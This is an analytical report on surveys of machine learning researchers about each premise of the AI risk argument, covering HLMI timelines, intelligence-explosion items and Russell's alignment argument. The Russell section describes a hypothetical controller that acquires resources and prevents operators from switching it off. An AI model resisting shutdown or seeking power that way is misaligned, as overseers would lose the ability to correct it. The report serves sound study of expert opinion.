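# What machine learning researchers say about the separate premises of the AI risk argument: the survey evidence

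## The argument, its premises and the surveys that ask about them

The artificial intelligence (AI) risk argument starts from the forecast that machines will come to outperform people and ends with the warning that the result could be a catastrophe for humanity. Survey teams have asked AI researchers about the future of their field since at least 2009. Newspapers most often quote the probability that researchers give to human extinction or something comparably bad. That number doesn't show which steps of the argument a researcher accepts, but some of the same questionnaires also include questions about the steps. The longest-running of these, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), has included many of these questions for machine learning researchers, in nearly the same wording, since 2016.

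### The chain of premises

Advocates state the argument in several ways. A short version has five steps:

1. Machines come to outperform people at all tasks, or nearly all.
2. Once machines do most of the research on AI, progress may accelerate sharply.
3. The systems that result may pursue goals that nobody intended.
4. Preventing this is hard.
5. Very capable systems with the wrong goals could therefore cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

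The steps about unintended goals and the difficulty of preventing them both concern the alignment problem, researchers' term for the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The argument does not strictly need the step about acceleration, but without it people would have longer to notice and correct faults. The step to catastrophe also assumes that a system with the wrong goals would try to gain power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on two rounds of ESPAI, describes power-seeking as key to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger, and cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI.

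A researcher can accept much of this argument and still reject its conclusion. She might expect that within twenty years a system will design proteins and plan laboratory work better than any biologist, that similar systems will speed up AI research, and that their goals could come out wrong. She might still put the chance of catastrophe near zero because she disagrees about how hard the problem is. She thinks the faults will show up early and in small ways, while engineers can still repair them. A colleague might reject the claim about unintended goals, expecting the same system to do exactly what its users tell it to do, and still give catastrophe a 10% chance because he thinks a user will sooner or later tell it to design a virus. He fears misuse, which is harm that people cause deliberately with a system that does as they ask.

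Suppose a researcher gives each of the five steps a probability of 80%, assuming the previous steps hold. She considers every step likely, but the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% a step, it is about 3%. Her total probability of catastrophe also includes catastrophes that happen in other ways. A survey could therefore find that most researchers agree with each premise but give catastrophe a low probability, or that many doubt one premise but give catastrophe a high probability.

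Nobody can do this multiplication with the real survey answers. ESPAI respondents give some views as years, some as probabilities, and some as ratings of importance or difficulty, and they do not estimate each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. The answers can show where agreement is broad and where it is weaker, but readers cannot derive the extinction estimate from them.

### Premise items, scenario items and overall-risk items

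A premise item is a question about one step of the argument. For example, respondents say when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which ESPAI defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other items concern an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does AI research makes progress many times faster within a few years, and the alignment problem, which the questionnaire presents by summarizing an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

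Scenario items instead describe a harm, and respondents rate how much concern it deserves over the next thirty years, from no concern to extreme concern. Of the eleven scenarios in the 2023 round, one restates the core of the chain: a powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe. Another, in which dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, matches the virus example above. A third, the spread of false information through deepfakes, does not require a machine that outperforms people. As Grace and colleagues point out, respondents may find a scenario worrying because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or for both reasons, and the ratings do not separate the two.

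In an overall-risk item, respondents estimate the probability of extinction or a comparably bad outcome, whatever path leads there. ESPAI contains two types. In the first, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. In the second, they estimate the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Each respondent receives one of three wordings of this second type. The broadest covers any future AI advance that causes such an outcome, another covers only outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third covers only outcomes within one hundred years.

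The researcher above who fears an engineered virus should report his full 10% under the broadest wording. He should report far less under the wording about control, because in his scenario the system never escapes anyone's control. Only the control wording comes close to the argument's conclusion, and even then a respondent may be thinking of a different loss of control from the one the argument describes.

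### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that researches the future of AI, has run four waves of ESPAI with various collaborators. Each wave is named for the year in which the researchers answered: 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The team collects the names of people who have published at leading AI venues, looks for their email addresses and writes to everyone it can reach. The first two waves covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added a third machine learning conference (ICLR), two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which is the main reason that wave has almost four times as many respondents as the one before. Respondents in 2023 who had published at the two original conferences held views very similar to those of the full sample, so the change of venues has little effect on comparisons over time.

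This sampling frame lets outsiders see who was eligible, which they cannot do when organisers pick "experts" by their own judgement. But it excludes people who work on AI and do not publish at these venues. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented as a result, since those companies have published less and less at the six venues, according to the 2024 report as described by Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. Most people in the frame specialise in building AI systems and have no particular training in forecasting or in the study of catastrophic risk.

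AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method describes how the team tries to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents, about $50 each in 2023. Before running the survey, it also had test respondents talk aloud while answering, to find out how they understood the wording. The section on how far the answers can be trusted discusses whether these efforts produced an unbiased sample.

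| Wave | Fielding | Venues | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | – | 352 | somewhat above the 2023 rate |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 (implied by the response rate) | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | around 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six as in 2023 | 19,874 | 1,580 (from 2,052 responses) | 10% |

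AI Impacts published the 2024 wave only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and confirms that number of respondents. The numbers of invitations and responses come from Portfolio, which reports that the total fell from 2,052 to 1,580 because the team removed people it had invited by mistake. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, also dates the answers to December 2024 and puts the response rate at roughly a tenth. The 10% response rate counts all 2,052 responses. Dividing 1,580 by all invitations would give 8%, but that understates the rate because the denominator still includes the invitations sent in error. AI Impacts also calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers "at the time", which cannot be right, since its 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

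The 2023 figures contain a smaller discrepancy. The 2,778 respondents are 14% of 20,000 people, so the team presumably contacted somewhat fewer than 20,000. Only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so the 2022 results are weaker for the later questions.

### Why each question has fewer answers than the survey has respondents

Most ESPAI questions go to a random subset of respondents, because each person is randomly assigned one of several blocks or wordings at each stage of the questionnaire. This keeps the survey to about 15 minutes while covering many more questions than one person would answer. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI, 1,345 rated the scenarios and about 650 judged what AI systems will be like in 2043. The wording about loss of control was shown to a quarter of the sample and received 661 answers.

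Some questions have fewer answers mainly because each was shown to a random subset of respondents, not because many people refused to answer, as readers have sometimes assumed. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 an average of 96% of those who saw a regular question answered it, and that 90% answered the most-skipped question. Each random subset represents the whole group of respondents, apart from sampling error.

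For a yes-or-no share near 50%, a subset of 660 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, by the usual 95% standard. In 2022 only 149 people answered the broadest wording of the extinction question, which raises the margin to about eight points. Small changes between 2022 and 2023 on a single item may therefore be noise. Because questions were assigned at random, the researchers who judged the intelligence explosion overlap only partly with those who judged the alignment problem, so the published totals show how many accept each premise but not how many accept all of them.

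The team also splits respondents at random to test for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is asked. Half of the respondents estimate the probability that machines will reach a milestone by a given year, and the other half name the year by which that probability reaches a given level. Each person keeps the same format throughout. The two formats give different dates, as later sections describe, and the random split lets the team measure the difference.

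### What the team added over time

The core of the questionnaire dates from 2016, when researchers answered questions about HLMI, the intelligence explosion, the long-run effects of HLMI, Russell's argument and the priority of safety research. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those of both earlier waves, so answers on the central premises can be compared over time.

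Other parts have a shorter history. Grace and colleagues report answers to two of the extinction wordings for 2022 and 2023, and to the one with the hundred-year limit for 2023 only. In 2023 they also added questions about whether some AI systems in 2043 will have each of eleven traits, such as taking actions to attain power, and whether users in 2028 will be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Other new questions that year covered a wider range of possible harms and the pace of progress that would make respondents most optimistic. These questions have comparable answers only from 2023 onward, after ChatGPT had launched and many people in the field had signed two public letters on AI safety.

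### Other surveys and whom they sampled

Several other surveys cover one or more of the same premises. Their samples differ, so a difference between two results may be due more to who answered than to a change of opinion.

The survey closest to ESPAI is a 2019 one by Zhang and colleagues, who invited 2,652 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and received 524 responses. Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 people from a target population of 6,323 in computational linguistics, a neighbouring field. The Generation Lab, a polling firm, questioned 216 computer science professors in 2023. Grace and colleagues summarise these three surveys alongside their own results. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed more AI researchers than any ESPAI wave, about 4,250 according to AI Impacts' comparison. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4% and criticises it for not being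 transparent about how it selected researchers, but AI Impacts organises a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, well before the current generation of systems. The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI and machine learning papers in October 2026, as Playtech.ro reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That poll includes questions about AI that improves itself and is far more recent than the last ESPAI wave, but it has so few respondents that it can support only rough comparisons.

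Forecasting studies survey different people. In 2022, Karger and colleagues questioned 88 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 59 experts in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk, and 15 specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The Forecasting Research Institute now runs an ongoing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists with ESPAI among the main sources of expert opinion. According to Insider.gr, which relays a Bloomberg article, the institute asks AI experts, practised forecasters and members of the public specific, measurable questions and later checks the accuracy of their answers. ESPAI does not score its respondents' answers this way, and most of its questions concern events too distant or too loosely specified to score soon.

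## Whether machines will surpass people, and whether progress would then explode

ESPAI addresses the first premise, that machines will outperform people, by asking when HLMI will exist. Respondents first read the definition of HLMI, with instructions to disregard tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They must also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, such as from a world war.

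### Dates for high-level machine intelligence

The date newspapers quote comes from averaging many forecasts. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to these points, which gives each respondent a probability for every future year. It then averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

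That year is when the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the date by which half of researchers expect HLMI. If one respondent gives a 95% chance by 2047 and another gives 5%, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is even. In 2023 some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team recorded as 100 million years. These respondents lower the average for every year, but the published date does not distinguish them from people who expect HLMI in two centuries.

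Grace and colleagues report the results of the first three waves, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the 2024 results. The table also includes a separate group of respondents' estimates of when a closely related milestone, full automation of labour, will be reached.

| Wave | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of full automation |
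|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2059 (later 2060) | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The table leaves out the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues because they changed the definition of HLMI. For the same reason, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing the two surveys.

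The 50% date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 wave, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after it. The forecast wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less in the 2023 wave. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks that had also appeared in the 2022 questionnaire, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners cannot tell from a new one by a particular artist. The dates were one year earlier on average than in 2022, though 11 of the 32 were later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, and near dates have less room to move than distant ones. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds less about when AI will do these tasks than about how much longer HLMI will take.

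In the average forecast, the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. This date depends mostly on the respondents with the shortest timelines, and their timelines did not shorten as the average did. The year 2025 has passed without HLMI, which is only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%.

Respondents disagree widely about when HLMI will arrive. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave it, on average, a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. In 2023 the Asian group still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all the others combined. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, twice as far as those who gave years for fixed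 probabilities. Yet only 10% of respondents that year thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 44% answered "not much", so many of them probably underestimate how divided their field is.

The respondents' specialism seems to matter less. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the original paper on the 2016 wave, compares its respondents with those of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who put an almost identical question to a broader group in 2017. Walsh's median dates for a 50% chance were 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in the 2016 wave.

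Even the newest of these dates, 2042, describes what researchers expected almost two years ago, which is a long time in this field.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

The respondents who dated full automation of labour answered a longer set of questions. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation arrives when this holds for every occupation. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and finally dated full automation.

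In 2023 respondents put full automation at 2116, 69 years after HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting, stitching and talking to the patient's family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what part of the job would remain beyond them. The gap between the two dates was 77 years in 2016, about 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. It has narrowed since 2022 only because both dates have come closer to the present; in each of the last three waves, full automation was roughly four times as far away as HLMI.

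Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisturbed, so respondents who expect major disruption may have given later dates for full automation, though they would have to expect a great deal of it to add seventy years. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations and mental work when they read about tasks. But the 2023 respondents expected that within 17 years a machine could wire a new house, which suggests that manual skill alone does not explain the gap.

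Two other explanations seem more promising. Thinking about a surgeon, a salesperson and the hardest job to automate brings to mind particular obstacles that the phrase "every task" may not. Respondents may also have pictured hospitals and shops replacing their staff, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Adoption takes longer than invention, and patients might refuse a robot surgeon for decades after it had become better than human surgeons.

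Researchers do not have one settled date for machines that surpass people. Their forecasts differ by more than half a century depending on how the question is worded, and because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, a difference between the two groups of respondents cannot explain the gap. On either wording, the average forecast eventually passes 50%. The surveys therefore support the capability premise much better as a claim about what will happen at some point than about the next twenty years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations and showing the range that covers the middle half of respondents, instead of the random selection of individual forecasts shown in earlier charts.

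The gap also affects the next premise, because progress can speed itself up only if machines can do research. In 2016 respondents expected the job of AI researcher to take many decades to automate. The median estimate was 80 years among those educated in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons. All three estimates are well above the 45 years that respondents in the same wave gave for machines that can do every task, which must include the tasks of an AI researcher.

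In 2023, when respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work. They may know better than outsiders how hard their work is to automate, or they may find it difficult to imagine being replaced. They expected machines to be capable of a single piece of research much sooner, giving a 50% chance that within 19 years a machine could run a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference.

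### The intelligence explosion argument as respondents read it

ESPAI contains three questions about an intelligence explosion, and each respondent who receives this topic answers one of them. In one, respondents judge the argument that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop "could" speed up technological progress by "more than an order of magnitude" in less than five years. Respondents choose one of five bands for the probability that the argument is "broadly correct".

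The condition covers nearly all research and development, including medicine, materials and energy, whereas many discussions of an intelligence explosion concern only research on AI. To meet the threshold, technological progress in general must also become more than ten times faster. A researcher might expect AI itself to improve ten times faster, but expect drug trials and the construction of chip factories to still take years. If she reads the question literally, she should call the argument unlikely, even though she expects something that many people would call an intelligence explosion.

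The word "could" works in the opposite direction, because it is easier to agree that a feedback loop could have this effect than that it will. Respondents also do not say how likely AI is to do most research, so a person who thinks it never will can still find the argument correct.

| Answer (probability that the argument is broadly correct) | 2016 (232 answers) | 2022 (386 answers) | 2023 (299 answers) |
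|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

The 2016 percentages come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, which lists the answers from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely". AI Impacts later gave slightly different figures for 2016, with 22% for "about even" and 25% for "quite unlikely". The 2023 percentages come from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the project's results posted on the forum LessWrong.

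In every wave, more respondents gave the argument a low probability than a high one. In 2016, 50% put its probability at 40% or below and 29% put it above 60%. Those shares were 46% and 33% in 2022, and 47% and 29% in 2023. The median answer was "about even chance" each time.

Grace and colleagues stress that since 2016 a majority has considered the explosion at least about as likely as not. This is correct for 2022 (54%) and 2023 (53%), but the 2016 share is 50% or 51%, depending on which set of figures one uses. The majority also depends on including respondents who put the chance at about even. Grouping them with the sceptics instead gives a larger majority, between 67% and 71%, who think the argument has an about even or lower chance of being right. Neither summary is wrong, but either one alone gives a misleading idea of where researchers stand.

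The samples are small, with a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the small changes in the combined shares mean little. Between 2016 and 2023 the expected date of HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but opinion about what would follow barely changed. Many researchers apparently concluded from large language models that very capable machines would come sooner, but not that such machines would set off a runaway process.

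### Fast progress without an explosion

For the other two questions on this topic, respondents assume that HLMI exists. One group estimates the chance that the rate of global technological improvement increases dramatically, "e.g. by a factor of ten", as a result of machine intelligence. Another group estimates the chance that machines become vastly better than humans at all professions (in the questionnaire, this means vastly more capable or vastly cheaper). Each respondent gives one probability for the first two years after HLMI and one for the first thirty.

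| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic rise in the rate of technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Individual answers varied much more than the medians. In 2016 the middle half of respondents put the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years at between 5% and 50%, and the chance of vastly better machines in the same period at between 1% and 25%.

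A researcher can give a tenfold speed-up an 80% chance and still be lukewarm about the explosion argument. Suppose she expects HLMI in 2045 but thinks companies and universities will then take fifteen years to hand their research over to machines, since HLMI requires only that machines be able to do the work. She sees an 80% chance that by 2070 an enormous artificial workforce will be running experiments around the clock and technology will be advancing ten times as fast as it did before.

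She gives the explosion argument only a 30% chance of being right. She expects the same fast progress as people who believe in the explosion, but over decades, and she attributes it instead to a large workforce that grows gradually. She also thinks each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find.

The published medians are compatible with each other in much the same way. Five years lies between two and thirty, so the probability should be between 20% and 80%, and "about even" is. The comparison is loose because one period begins when HLMI exists and the other when AI does nearly all research. No respondent answered both questions, so the data cannot show how many people hold the combination of views in the example.

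At both dates, respondents gave a dramatic speed-up in progress a higher probability than vastly superior machines. This fits better with the idea that machines somewhat better and cheaper than human workers would accelerate progress because there can be so many of them than with the classic account of an intelligence explosion. In the classic account, machines quickly become far more intelligent than people, and this superiority drives the acceleration.

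Answers to another part of the questionnaire give a possible reason to doubt the feedback loop. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if one of its inputs had been scarcer. In 2022 the median estimates were 25% less progress with half as much researcher effort, and 60% less if the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of five instead of twenty.

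If progress is proportional to researcher effort raised to a fixed power *a*, the estimate that half the effort gives 75% of the progress implies that 0.5ᵃ = 0.75, so *a* is about 0.415. On this rough calculation, ten times the effort would make progress only about 2.6 times faster (10^0.415), and a tenfold speed-up would require roughly 250 times the effort.

The formula extends the answers far beyond the situation respondents considered, so the result is only an illustration. A believer in the explosion could reply that cheap artificial researchers might easily supply 250 times the effort and do better research, though a sceptic could answer that these researchers would still have to wait for chips. In 2023 respondents again rated the falling cost of computing the most important of the five inputs, with researcher effort and better algorithms the least important. Grace and colleagues suspect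 that some people misunderstood these questions, because an unexpectedly large number answered 0% or 100%.

### What other groups of experts expect

Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013 also covered the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, but used a less demanding definition of human-level AI. Their HLMI had to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, whereas ESPAI's must beat people at every task. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

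The closest ESPAI figures are 10% within two years and 50% within thirty in 2016, and 10% and 60% in the next two waves. The two-year answers match, but the earlier respondents were more confident about thirty years, even though their question started from less capable machines. Their target was also lower, covering most professions rather than all, and Müller and Bostrom selected their experts differently. The comparison therefore does not establish that experts became more sceptical after 2013, but it does show that two quite different samples considered a jump to superintelligence unlikely within two years and at least as likely as not within thirty.

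People at the leading AI companies may hold different views from the academics who make up most of ESPAI's respondents (82% in 2016). Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was possible, but disagreed about when it might come. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers.

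Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many of their worries concerned who would control the process. They feared that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Twenty-five interviews cannot establish how common a view is. But if the difference between academics and company researchers is real, ESPAI probably understates how seriously the people closest to the most advanced systems take this premise. They see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe their work will be momentous.

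Forecasters gave lower probabilities, but they answered a different question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be a threefold speed-up, far below ESPAI's tenfold threshold, and the question covered only progress in AI. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on projects that take a month.

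These participants did not assume that HLMI existed or that AI did nearly all research, and they were thinking only about the next few years, so their lower numbers do not contradict ESPAI. The increase to 18% shows how much their forecasts depended on assuming AI systems that beat human researchers at month-long projects, though even then they thought a threefold speed-up unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions two bottlenecks that could hold progress back: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

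In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 27 of the 103 respondents (26.2%) said that recursive self-improvement already exists. Even if the 103 were a random sample of everyone who writes AI papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 35%, and five more people with strong opinions would have moved the result by almost five points. The term is also vague. A respondent may answer yes because a model wrote some of the code for its successor, or no because people still decide what to build. Neither answer is much evidence about whether technology could advance ten times faster within five years.

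The respondents may also have been unusually worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI wave, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ and opinion may have changed in three years, but the gap could also arise if the most concerned authors were more likely to respond.

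### How much AI research AI already does

The condition in ESPAI's explosion argument looked remote in 2016, but evidence from 2026 suggests that part of it is now close to being met. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the leading companies have almost completely handed over the execution of AI research to AI systems, including most of the coding and the preparation of training data. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Anthropic also estimates that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, but this is level three on a scale from zero to five, where people are still involved. The condition refers to "nearly all research and development", while this evidence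 covers only AI research at a few companies, not research in medicine, energy or manufacturing. There is less evidence on the speed-up itself. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", but this is one company's expectation, not a measurement of how fast technology in general is advancing.

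## Whether alignment is an important problem, a hard one, and one to work on now

Researchers can be confident that machines will surpass people and still be unsure what those machines will do. ESPAI uses one passage by Stuart Russell to cover the next two steps of the argument, about unintended goals and the difficulty of preventing them. After reading it, respondents judge whether the problem is important, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on today. A separate question is whether society should give AI safety research in general a higher priority.

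### The passage respondents read

Russell published the text in 2014 on the website Edge, as part of a discussion titled "The Myth of AI". The questionnaire introduces it as a summary of an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Russell's concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He measures a decision's quality by its expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a score, and expected utility is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A system with this ability is good at finding actions that score highly, but the score may not reflect what people care about.

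Russell then describes two problems. First, the utility function may not match human values, which are "very difficult to pin down". Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire physical and computational resources because these help it succeed at its task, even if it does not value them for their own sake.

In the last part of the passage, Russell considers a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. He claims that the system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

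For example, a reservoir releases ten units of water a day, with *x* units going to farmland and *y* staying in the river, so *x* + *y* = 10. The operators instruct a control system to maximise the harvest, which rises with *x*. Here *n* is two and *k* is one, because there are two variables and the objective depends only on *x*. The best solution by that objective is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry, although nobody wanted to harm it. The product *xy* might have been a better description of what people wanted, since it is high only when both the fields and the river get water. By that measure, the best solution is five units each, which scores 25, while the system's solution scores zero.

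The river runs dry because the fields need its water. If the fields had a separate supply, the system would not need to draw on the river, and leaving the river out of the objective would do no harm. How often Russell's warning applies therefore depends on how many of the things people value compete with the system's task for water, energy, space or money. Almost none do when the system plays chess, but many do when it manages a city's infrastructure.

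The damage also depends on how capable the controller is. A weak controller that can only raise the farmland's share from five units to six does little damage, even though its instructions contain the same mistake. A strong one would leave the riverbed dry, but its operators could still correct the objective and refill the river. Russell's point about survival and resources makes this correction less certain. A controller that is switched off delivers no water to the fields, so a sufficiently capable one would score higher by preventing its operators from switching it off. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

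A respondent might agree with Russell that designers forget to specify things they care about, and that powerful optimisation makes such omissions harmful, but doubt that a system would ever resist being switched off. The questionnaire allows only one answer for all of these claims and includes no counterargument. A respondent today might add that Russell describes a kind of system that few people build, since developers train language models on human writing and ratings without writing out a utility function. A defender of Russell could reply that training still favours whatever earns high ratings, which may differ from what people want.

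### The answers since 2016

The first question is whether the argument "points at an important problem", and respondents choose from two negative and three positive answers. In the other two, they compare the problem with "other problems in AI" on five-point scales with midpoints of "as valuable" and "as hard".

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
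| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

| How hard is this problem compared with other problems in AI? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
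| Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| As hard | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |

| How valuable is work on it today compared with other problems in AI? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |

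The 2016 figures come from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, and the later ones from AI Impacts' results pages for each wave. Between 1,274 and 1,322 people answered each question in 2023, which gives a margin of error of just under three percentage points. The earlier waves were smaller, so their figures are less precise. The tables stop at 2023 because neither the online summary of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* nor Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave includes the answers to these three questions.

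The 2017 paper lists the second-highest importance rating as "an important problem", while the later results pages list it as "a very important problem". The paper may have shortened the label. But if respondents in 2016 saw the weaker wording, it was easier to choose, and the true rise in perceived importance is larger than the table shows.

In 2023, 86% of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, and 54% chose one of the two highest ratings. 57% also thought it harder than other problems in AI. Both steps of the argument, as ESPAI words them, therefore have majority support. But thinking the problem is harder than others in AI does not imply that researchers will fail to solve it in time. A respondent could call it harder because they expect it to take fifteen years and most other problems in the field to take less than ten.

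Most of the change came between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents choosing one of the two highest importance ratings rose from 39% to 58%, and the share calling the problem harder or much harder rose from 33% to 57%. ChatGPT cannot have caused this shift, because OpenAI launched it after the 2022 wave closed. Forecasts of HLMI did not move sharply until the 2023 wave, so researchers seem to have become more receptive to the alignment argument well before they concluded that HLMI was close.

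Some of that shift may have come from newcomers to the field. The 2016 wave covered researchers who had published at the two conferences in 2015, and the 2022 wave covered those who had published there in 2021. To compare the same people over time, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. However, the percentages in the tables come from the main survey, so they don't show how much of the shift came from people changing their minds.

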